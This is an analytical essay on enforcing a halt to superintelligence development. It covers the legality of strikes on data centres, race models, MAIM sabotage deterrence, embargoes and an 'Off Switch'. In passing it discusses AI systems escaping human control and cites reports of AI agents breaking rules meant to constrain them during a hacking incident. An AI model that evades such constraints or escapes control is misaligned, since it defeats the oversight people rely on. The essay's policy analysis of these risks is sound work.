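Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits both the threat and the use of force, as Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* notes. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. So if bombing a non-signatory's data centre is illegal, a standing threat to bomb it is also illegal.

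The Charter allows two exceptions. The first is force that the Security Council has authorised. Under Article 39, the Council can act on a threat to international peace, which the paper *Internet Attacks* explains is a lower bar than self-defence. The second is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". ARROWS, a law firm, points out that this wording arguably requires the attack to have happened already. Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack if it is necessary and proportionate.

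MIRI describes its agreement as acknowledging a right to strike, which assumes that states already have one. Article XII bases this right on Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that the scale and speed of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". This differs greatly from the usual meaning of self-defence, because a company that trains a forbidden model has not attacked anyone and probably does not intend to. The harm does not have to be imminent either. States may act against someone who "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing" superintelligence, so only the start of the work must be imminent, and that could be years before any danger. Most strikes under Article XII would therefore be preventive, and Mueller notes that merely preventive war is usually illegal, though preemptive war may be legal.

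Supporters could reply that the Charter was not written with superintelligence in mind, and that waiting for it to attack would mean waiting until nobody could defend themselves. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, makes the related claim that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. But that claim would not cover a firm that broke the training limit for ordinary commercial reasons. Other states could also use the same reasoning. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a right to act against threats before they were fully formed, and it invaded Iraq the next year.

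Signatories would have agreed to the strikes in advance, which helps the legal case a little. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in member states to stop genocide and other grave crimes, but only if the assembly of members decides to, whereas Article XII leaves the decision to the attacker. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives states' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under other treaties.

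A country that attacked a non-signatory would have to rely on self-defence or the Security Council, just as it would if the halt did not exist, because the non-signatory hasn't agreed to anything. One participant in the 2023 debate said for this reason that Yudkowsky's plan to attack outsiders was not treaty enforcement. Another replied that a country outside the Biological Weapons Convention that flagrantly ignored it would surely expect retaliation, perhaps military. The first argument is stronger, because under the convention members can take complaints to the Security Council, but nobody is authorised to attack. Nobody bombed the Soviet Union when it built an enormous secret germ-weapons programme, even though it had joined the convention.

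Other governments use the legality of a strike to decide whether it is enforcement or aggression. An unlawful strike gives the target a right of self-defence, and its allies may conclude that their defence pacts apply. If the Security Council has authorised the strike, the target has no such right and its allies have a good reason to stay out. Authorisation also affects how much help the attacker gets. More than thirty countries joined the authorised war over Kuwait in 1991. In 2003 the United States had no new authorisation to invade Iraq, France and Germany opposed the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory.

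Attacking a data centre also raises legal problems. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless it has grounds to conclude that the site contributes to military action or is intended to. An illegal training run may not meet that test. Even if the site has some military use, the attacker must weigh the likely harm to civilians who depend on the same computers.

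People may also fail to recognise an enforcement strike, because data centres have become targets in ordinary wars. According to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026), reports emerged on 3 March 2026 that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. This was apparently the first direct military attack on a giant American cloud company.

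The cleanest legal solution would be a Security Council resolution, passed in advance, declaring unauthorised training above the limit a threat to peace. It could bind every UN member, including countries outside the halt. The Council did something comparable in 2004, when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But any of the five permanent members could veto such a resolution, and none is likely to authorise attacks on itself.

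### Which objections better drafting could meet

Several of these objections apply to a threat that is vague or controlled by one state. With a Council mandate, a strike on an outsider would be lawful, and fewer countries would see it as aggression. If an independent body had to confirm each violation, one state could not so easily use the halt as a pretext for a strike. Giving other countries access to the best existing models would make joining look less like accepting permanent second place. A fixed numerical limit would ease the fear that a strike could be set off too easily, as long as nobody could lower the limit suddenly.

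Other objections apply to any threat of force, however carefully it is worded. A country that fears bombing has some reason to bury its chips, and one that has already broken out has a reason to finish quickly. Both effects might be small if outsiders could count the chips reliably and a breakout took years. A harder problem to fix is that the threat is least credible against the countries best able to build superintelligence. The coalition could limit its threat to countries it would be willing to bomb. But then it would need another way to hold the United States and China to the halt, and smaller countries would know that the rule applied only to them.

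## The case for restraint without a standing threat

If a coalition can't credibly threaten to bomb the United States or China, something else has to keep both countries in a halt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that self-interest could do this, and they start from the case for racing.

Katzke and Futerman argue against an American race to superintelligence from two assumptions that its supporters usually make: that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Rivals would see a system able to overpower a nuclear-armed state as a threat to their survival, so they would have reason to attack the project before its builders could finish. The system would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to take over their own country. A government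 that cared most about survival would therefore prefer that nobody built it.

They call this a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think that even inspections that are far from perfect could keep both sides in the halt.

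Katzke and Futerman quote Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes and answer that, once political leaders commonly understood the danger, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". On this view, rivals might still attack a superintelligence project, and everyone would know it. Katzke and Futerman only doubt that a treaty has to provide for such an attack.

The one-in-nine figure depends on treating defeat as only slightly worse than a race. If a government scored being left at a rival's mercy as −50 instead of 0, it would need to be about 86% sure of the rival's restraint. Katzke and Futerman give their own example in which restraint fails. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it will build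 its own.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a less hopeful premise, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In this model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes things worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. In both models, therefore, the outcome depends heavily on how much leaders fear a common disaster.

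### What leaders would have to believe

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) offers a way to estimate how much states would have to fear losing control of superintelligence before they chose restraint. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Suppose the winner takes everything, so that if it keeps control, its payoff is 1 and the loser's is 0. If it loses control, each state's payoff is −*C*.

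Under the formulas, a race between two evenly matched, well-informed enemies is the only stable outcome if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma, in which they could settle into either a joint pause or a race. If *C* is above about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced.

In an uneven contest, where the leading state would win 95% of the time on equal terms, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. But the trailing state races unless *C* is above about 3.9, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion, and it is what the enforcers fear from a halt without force.

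In this model, a pause is temporary, and one side still wins safely afterward. A halt lasting decades would probably suit the leading state less than the model implies, and suit the state behind it more.

The model also assumes that both states know *C*, but in practice each government would act on its own estimate. Roussel and colleagues think official concern is rising, and cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. More recent evidence is less encouraging. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They see no clear sign that China is racing towards it, which makes restraint more plausible, but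 they warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing.

A leader who dismisses superintelligence has little reason to race for it. The harder case is a leader who believes in its power but not its danger. Katzke and Futerman could reply that this view is inconsistent, since a machine able to defeat a superpower's armies could also defeat its owner's. The reply is sound, but leaders are often inconsistent, and the argument works only if every capable government accepts it.

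Persuading governments that superintelligence is dangerous also carries a risk, because it would show them how powerful the technology is, and some might decide to build it. Mueller advises the country that leads in AI not to oversell AI's military potential to a nervous rival.

### Stability without a halt

Mazarr finds MAIM's threats neither believable nor safe, and proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would watch Chinese AI closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. It would also prepare American society for the harm AI might do, for example by protecting critical infrastructure and improving cybersecurity. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to be enough.

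He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so neither country would suddenly gain mastery over the other. If he is right, neither side needs to rush to strike. Leaders who expected a sudden leap might strike anyway, but he sees no sign that either government expects one now.

Under this plan, a state that speeds up breaks no rule, and its rival protects itself by keeping pace. A halt could not offer that protection, because it would forbid both sides from continuing development. Enforcers would add that no amount of resilience protects a country from a superintelligence that has escaped human control. But a halt could include a version of the pledge, in which each side promised to leave the other's data centres alone as long as inspectors found them within the limits. That would help with the problem of assurance without requiring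 anyone to give up the threat against violators.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way for the United States to get through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, without a strategic disaster. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Under the rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to knock out and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI gives a rival. Frelinger and Mueller say the strategy is meant neither to win the AI race nor to slow it, so it is not a plan for a halt.

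A halt could still be calmer if governments thought they could survive a rival's head start, because they would have less reason to bomb at the first suspicion and could give sanctions time to work. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives some grounds for that confidence, since he expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the states that have them.

### Making attacks fail, cost too much or seem unnecessary

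Mueller also distinguishes three ways a country can keep others from attacking its AI projects. It can make attacks likely to fail, make them do the attacker more harm than good, or make them unnecessary.

Hiding and hardening data centres can make attacks fail, but a country has to pay for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. AI also depends on chip factories, power lines and skilled people, so an attacker can look for whichever part the country has left exposed. Mueller also counts striking the attacker's weapons before it can use them as a way to make attacks fail, though he warns that such strikes could set off a major war.

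A country can try to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Threatening only the attacker's own data centres may not be enough, because a state losing the AI race might willingly give up its AI industry to eliminate its rival's. The country would then have to threaten targets outside the AI industry, which can make the threat less credible. Threatening retaliation also does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, as a saboteur or hacker might.

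Attacks become unnecessary when the rival finds the status quo acceptable. Mueller's suggestions include joint research, technology exchanges, and even leaving one's own AI sites open to attack as a sign of good faith. He warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments trust actions more than words. He writes that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves.

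Mueller's advice is meant for countries that want to keep developing AI, so it only partly applies to a halt. Defences and threats of retaliation would also help violators. The rewards are more useful, because a government that cheated could lose the security and computing access that Scher and colleagues would offer members. Enforcers can object that a government that expects superintelligence to be worth far more than any such reward would cheat anyway.

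### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls in the "dead zone" for arms control because of how hard it is for outsiders to tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. Nuclear power is fairly easy to inspect because a visit to a power station shows little about a country's other weapons. AI is much harder to inspect because the same software could manage a company's supply chain or an army's.

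Katzke and Futerman use the same theory, from an earlier paper by Vaynman and Volpe, to reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. AI is widely used, but no economy yet depends on a superintelligence, and a project to build one would need the largest data centres, which outsiders could distinguish from most civilian ones. A narrow ban could therefore leave most AI alone. They concede that this would change if developers learned to split training across many sites or to train with far less computing power. MIRI's draft goes well beyond a narrow ban by requiring monitoring of even small clusters, so it would face more of the secrecy problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

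Vaynman and Volpe point out that governments can make technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space programmes still launched from above ground.

For AI, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military systems distinct. It could require those systems to carry digital watermarks, run on special hardware or stay on separate networks. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow its standards to get advanced military AI from its members. Companies would join largely for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if shut out of the markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

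The cartel would let AI keep advancing, so, like Rideout, it is not a halt. Vaynman and Volpe also say it would hold only if cheating brought a limited and short-lived advantage and the first state to reach AGI did not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. People who want a halt expect that neither condition would hold for superintelligence.

### When one state defects

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching today's best systems, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take. But countries that wanted a halt to last decades could not ignore a defector for long.

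A coalition that had ruled out force could still impose sanctions. The lost trade might well outweigh the gains for a government that expected ordinary commercial profits from AI. Sanctions would matter much less to a leader who expected superintelligence to make his country too powerful for others to coerce, and who had to endure them only until training finished.

Refusing to sell chips is more promising, because even a leader whom no punishment would deter can't train the system without enough chips. But the refusal has to start early, since an embargo doesn't affect chips a country already owns.

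The American attempt to keep advanced chips from China shows how hard such an embargo is to maintain. Vaynman and Volpe note that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek continued to produce competitive models. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has also repeatedly loosened its own rules, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is only a rough guide to an embargo under a halt, because China has a huge economy and its own chip industry. A smaller country facing a ban enforced by both the United States and China would have far fewer other sources of chips. But in the long run, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which an embargo could not prevent.

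Cutting a country off from shared computing would work faster. If its hospitals and companies ran their AI in data centres abroad, the coalition could end their access on the day it confirmed a violation. That is a reason to offer access generously, since a country that relied on it would need fewer chips of its own. A cautious government might see the risk of relying on foreign data centres and build its own.

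The history of nuclear exports suggests that exclusion does not always work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, barred India from sensitive technology until granting it an exemption in 2008, yet India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Exclusion may have discouraged other countries, but in Yudkowsky's view a halt would need exclusion to work every time.

These penalties would hurt most in countries that depend on others for chips and trade, and least in the United States and China. The threat of airstrikes is also weakest against those two countries, so even the enforcers have to rely heavily on the shared fear that Katzke and Futerman describe to restrain them. The enforcers' case is stronger against a smaller state that already has the chips it needs and does not mind sanctions. The coalition would then have to use force or let the training finish. Katzke and Futerman's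 own reasoning implies that somebody might well attack, and if so, there seems to be little reason not to warn that state in advance.

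## Mutual deterrence by sabotage, and how it differs from treaty enforcement

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on the expectation that somebody would attack a superintelligence project with or without a treaty. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, each power would expect its rivals to sabotage any AI project that might let it dominate them, and so would see little point in starting one.

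As Mazarr points out, MAIM is one of three parts of a larger strategy. The other two are stopping the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips and similar technology, and making sure no rival reaches superintelligence first. This strategy differs from a halt because companies would go on improving their models, and the threat of sabotage would discourage only a dash for dominance.

### From spying to strikes

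Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, restated the argument in AI Frontiers in September 2025, in a reply to critics. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to see a superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. They argue that the only state with superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even America's allies would have reason to fear that the United States might lose control of it.

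Hendrycks and Khoja also think rivals could stop the project. The data centres are hard to move underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a determined state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* seeks most to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems, with no people involved. A country only a few months ahead could use a recursion to gain a lead that nobody could close. People would also be most likely to lose control during a recursion, because they would have little part in designing each new system.

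A government would escalate in steps, beginning by spying on its rival's laboratories. If it saw something alarming, it could move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly leaves time to negotiate. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, gives another reason to go slowly: the attacker often cannot know whether a mild attack will be enough until it has tried one.

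Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed measures to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they found threatening and how they might respond. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. In time, they would let inspectors in and verify where their chips were.

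There is a precedent for asking a country to leave its most valuable machines exposed to sabotage. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM's supporters sometimes present it as a prediction and sometimes as advice. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that they expected MAIM to become the default, then set out what the United States must do for it to work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticized this in April 2025. One defender of MAIM, replying under their *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, separated the two claims. The prediction is that states can cripple each other's AI projects and have good reason to. The recommendation is to keep this true as the technology changes, for example by agreeing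 to concentrate their computing power in a few places even after they no longer need to.

Delaney later tried to put a number on the prediction, using the case of China reacting to an American project. He broke it into three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China therefore attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
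3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, so he multiplies the figures and gets roughly 25%. The result is sensitive to small disagreements. It would be 51% if every step were given 80%, and 13% if every step were given 50%.

Delaney's 25% is also not quite the chance that deterrence works, because his second step requires China to attack, which would mean its threat had failed. He acknowledges that American leaders who anticipated this might decide not to race, or at least not to race where China could see. A six-month delay would satisfy his definition, though people who want a halt think it might have to last for decades.

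To judge whether MAIM is desirable, Delaney compares a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. The choice depends on how bad the war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how much worse it would be to share the future with China than to let the United States dominate it. Someone who favours MAIM would put data centres far from towns and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that a rival could look inside and interfere without missiles. Those who would rather see America race would fortify the data centres and threaten severe retaliation against any attack.

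### Seeing the line

A government that threatens to sabotage a dangerous project has to be able to recognise one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much as either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than American companies were spending, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress might also come in bursts too quick for anyone to react to, and it could happen in any of a dozen or more American laboratories. A government that can spy on a rival's research can also steal it, so both sides would try hard to keep spies out.

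Mistaking a harmless project for a threat, or missing a real threat, could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud-computing service. In another, American spies miss a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence first. Fear of missing a threat would add to governments' temptation to strike first.

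Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but deny that it counts against MAIM. They think two countries racing to superintelligence would be frightened and badly informed even without MAIM, and that its sabotage ladder, talks and inspections would make mistakes rarer. That is a fair answer to somebody who would otherwise let the race go on, but a much weaker one to somebody who wants a halt, because a halt is meant to end the race that creates the danger.

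The two sides also disagree about speed. Abecassis thinks a recursion might run too fast for a rival to notice it and respond, and calls it about as late a line as anyone could draw. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. Even if they are right, a rival would have to notice when the recursion began. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that its early stages may already be visible, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies. The share of research that AI does can rise towards 100% without a sudden jump, which leaves a rival no obvious day on which to object.

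Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state has to say what will trigger the sabotage and can't detect that trigger until inspectors are in place. It could threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets outside the AI industry, but he thinks states would have reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

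Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger, since many laws rely on words like "reasonable" and still restrain people. Tax law mostly avoids such words, and they consider it fragile for that reason. Yudkowsky chose tax law as his model of force that people can predict and avoid, so he and the supporters of MAIM want nearly opposite things from a threat. A vague threat suits a government that only wants its rival to stay well back from danger, but a precise rule works better if it also wants the rival to feel safe, because a rival that doesn't know where the line is can never be sure that it has complied.

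### Whether sabotage would be enough

A threat needs more than a visible line to deter anyone. Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence and thinks MAIM has trouble with nearly all of them. The first three concern the line: nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, outsiders can monitor it, and both sides know where it is. The state making the threat must be both able and willing to carry it out. The target must expect to lose more than it could gain, and must take such costs into account when it decides. Abecassis allows, however, that risk-averse leaders might give up a project they expected to fail.

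Much of Abecassis's case rests on the difference between denial, which deters by making a goal harder to reach, and punishment, which deters by penalizing those who pursue it. MAIM begins as denial, but developers monitor their training runs closely and save their work, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. A government that expects an AI project to let it dominate the world will put up with sabotage that merely slows the project down. The attacker would then have to threaten things outside the AI industry, and Abecassis thinks the danger of a wider war is greatest at that point.

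The conditions under which a nuclear first strike is worthwhile show how much sabotage would have to achieve. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a strike is worth making only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *I* is the cost of preparing it, and *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails. If π is one half, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 102. Without retaliation, *D* is 0 and any prize above 2 is enough. The paper concludes that a race to human-level AI lacks the restraint that retaliation provides, because the loser could not retaliate once the winner had such a system.

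MAIM would deter by lowering a project's chance of success rather than by threatening retaliation. In the same example, with *D* still at 0, sabotage that cut that chance from 50% to 5% would raise the prize needed to justify the project from 2 to 20. Sabotage would have to cut the chance to about 1% to deter as strongly as retaliation did. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Abecassis's worry that when the prize is enormous, a threat that only makes success unlikely may not stop anyone. Fear of losing control of superintelligence would strengthen deterrence, because a failed project could then harm its owner far more than the loss of the money spent on it.

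Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state that could not be deterred. Such a state would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research. If its rivals had threatened to sabotage recursion in particular, it might choose a slower and safer route. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would know what kind of state they faced. All three points are reasonable, but they describe ways of slowing a race. For someone who thinks the first superintelligence will kill everyone, a slower race is useful only if it gives governments time to stop.

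### Who would attack, and who would back down

Even a state with the means to attack might not do it. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard training an AI model as legitimate business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. MAIM would require leaders to reverse that view. Leaders would also have to be very confident that a rival was about to become dominant, which is hard when the gap between the two countries is small. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States at the time.

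Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them even when little is at stake, so the lower steps of the ladder are not hard to imagine. They add that attitudes can change quickly, since almost nobody in 1930 would have taken MAD seriously. They also argue that a six-month gap would no longer be small if the leader began a recursion.

Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will ever lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not react in time to American progress. It might also hold back because it expects to copy or steal whatever the Americans build. He thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, which makes a settlement likelier, though politicians might see giving way as weakness. A settlement would also be easier if China offered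 to slow down too, since Washington would probably hit back at a country that sabotaged American AI while building its own. Russia may have the strongest motive to act of the three, because it has many nuclear weapons and little hope of keeping up in AI.

Nuclear weapons make the problem worse. In 2018 the first Trump administration suggested that the United States might answer a severe enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats of this kind as proof that a vague red line can deter, because no enemy has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite lesson, which fits the case better. If the threat of nuclear retaliation keeps China from attacking the grid, it may well keep China from attacking American data centres too, which would make China's own threat to sabotage them hard to believe.

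Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over something as harmless-looking as computer research. They make an exception for a rival whose AI was plainly going through an intelligence explosion, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. So the threat would be most believable very late, when there was least time to carry it out. Their argument also implies that persuading leaders to take superintelligence seriously could make a preventive war more likely, since the leaders' present complacency reduces that risk even as it makes it more likely that somebody will build a dangerous system.

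### The charge that MAIM is coercive and unstable

Within weeks of the proposal, three RAND researchers criticised the threat of sabotage as unilateral and coercive (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state that reaches for total power is the one doing the coercing and threatening to stop it is self-protection.

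The United States could regard its own project as a precaution against China, while China could regard sabotaging that project as a precaution against the United States. Neither would have agreed to let the other judge. This lack of consent, more than the threat itself, makes MAIM more coercive than a treaty with penalties.

Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat might not work even if everyone believed it. A state that was attacked would lose no more than the AI programme it would otherwise have to give up, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. This argument is too strong if the line is drawn at recursion, because a country could stay behind that line and keep its data centres, customers and existing models, much of which bombs would destroy. The argument works better against a mild threat, since a state that expects only a few months' delay has little reason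 to hold back.

Mazarr has since added that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He thinks crisis stability kept the peace then, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first successfully. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two systems differ, and say critics should stop judging MAIM by the rules of Cold War deterrence. MAIM does not require anyone to survive an attack and retaliate, and it needs to last only some years, until states can arrange something more stable.

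That second point lowers the standard MAIM has to meet, but it doesn't answer Mazarr's objection. A system that rewards striking first would be dangerous in every crisis, however few years the system lasted. Mueller, another of the three RAND critics, now favors the rideout strategy he and Frelinger proposed, which depends on a hardened AI industry, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want the industry to stay vulnerable.

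### What better hacking would change

AI's growing skill at hacking could alter the balance, though it is unclear in whose favour. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone could end a rival's programme, but they also call AI a potent tool for undermining cyber defence. Their evidence that AI systems already break the rules meant to constrain them includes two reports from August 2026 on a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

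If hacking becomes easier, a state could do more damage without firing a missile, which would make the lower steps of MAIM's ladder more useful. But MAIM works only if the country that is behind can stop the one that is ahead, and the country with the best AI would probably also have the best tools for attack and defence. Better hacking could therefore weaken MAIM at the worst time, when the leader's systems had become good enough to protect the laboratory that made them.

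Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that advances in cyber offence or defence might change that. MAIM's defender in the replies to their essay called such theft arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Two rivals might be calmer if each could copy the other's work, but under a halt theft would be a serious failure, because it would give one more government a powerful model.

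Cyberattacks are also easy to misread. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems, so that both sides expected to win. Wildeford and Delaney say AI could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because a state that expects sabotage will hold back even if it never learns who did it. That may be true of the state's decisions about its AI project, but its generals would still want to retaliate after an attack, and they might retaliate against the wrong country.

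### MAIM and an enforced halt compared

MIRI's draft agreement is the most detailed plan for a halt that members would enforce, and the table compares it with MAIM.

| | MAIM | Enforced halt (MIRI's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who threatens whom | Rival powers threaten each other, chiefly the United States and China | Any member may act against any violator, whether or not it has joined |
| What is forbidden | Nothing formally; rivals object to bids for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored clusters above a small size, and some research |
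| Who decides to attack | The leaders of the rival state | The leaders of the attacking state; the Executive Council can recommend action |
| What outsiders inspect | Whatever their spies can reach, plus anything the rivals agree to show each other | Declared data centres, chips and larger training runs |
| Whether states agree to strikes beforehand | No, although they may discuss their ladders | Members do; outsiders do not |
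| What happens after a strike | Nothing fixed: the target may stop, negotiate, rebuild or retaliate | The attacks end when the forbidden work stops, members do not retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack |

The two plans are most similar in letting the attacker judge the evidence for itself. The draft agreement adds a review afterwards, but the United States and China could each block it. Anyone who objects to MAIM because one frightened government could start a war should have a similar objection to Article XII.

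MAIM and treaty enforcement differ most in what they are meant to prevent. MAIM aims to stop one country from getting too far ahead of another, as its defender explained in the replies to Wildeford and Delaney. If the United States and China stayed level until they reached superintelligence, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other, unless it feared that its rival would lose control. In Delaney's version of the recommendation, they reach superintelligence together, slowly and under constant threat. A halt limits how far anyone may develop AI, so two countries that broke the training cap together would both be in violation.

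*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) likewise argues that even if the United States and China somehow made a credible promise never to use AI to dominate each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for profit and lose control of it. Deterrence between rivals protects poorly against a mistake that both are making.

Both plans would have countries keep their data centres easy to find and disable, which creates a security problem. As Barnett and Scher put it, a laboratory's defences would have to keep out terrorists but let in a rival government. A treaty could partly solve this by giving inspectors authorized access, so that the laboratory could secure everything else. Without a treaty, the laboratory has to leave the same weaknesses open to everyone and hope that only governments have the skill to exploit them.

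### From sabotage to an off switch

Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favour a halt, but they don't expect governments to agree to one soon. They ask first for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let the world stop dangerous AI work if it decided to. For example, inspectors would know where the chips were, and officials would know who had the authority to shut them down. Someone who thinks a halt would be foolish today might still want that option. The switch could also let governments briefly ban some kinds of work without stopping everything.

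A halt could then come in three stages. If an AI system had escaped or nearly caused a disaster, governments would first deal with the emergency. They would then pause AI development for months or years while they built the institutions for a moratorium that could last decades. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might pause alone at first if it was far enough ahead, but that with a small lead it would need China to stop at the same time.

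"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" treats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as one version of a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which AI advances slowly because countries sabotage each other's projects or threaten to. The paper leaves open how likely or stable this scenario would be. Countries would need to see each other's work clearly and be able to disrupt it before anyone gained a decisive lead. Sabotage might also stop working over time, as countries used up their methods and learned to block each other's.

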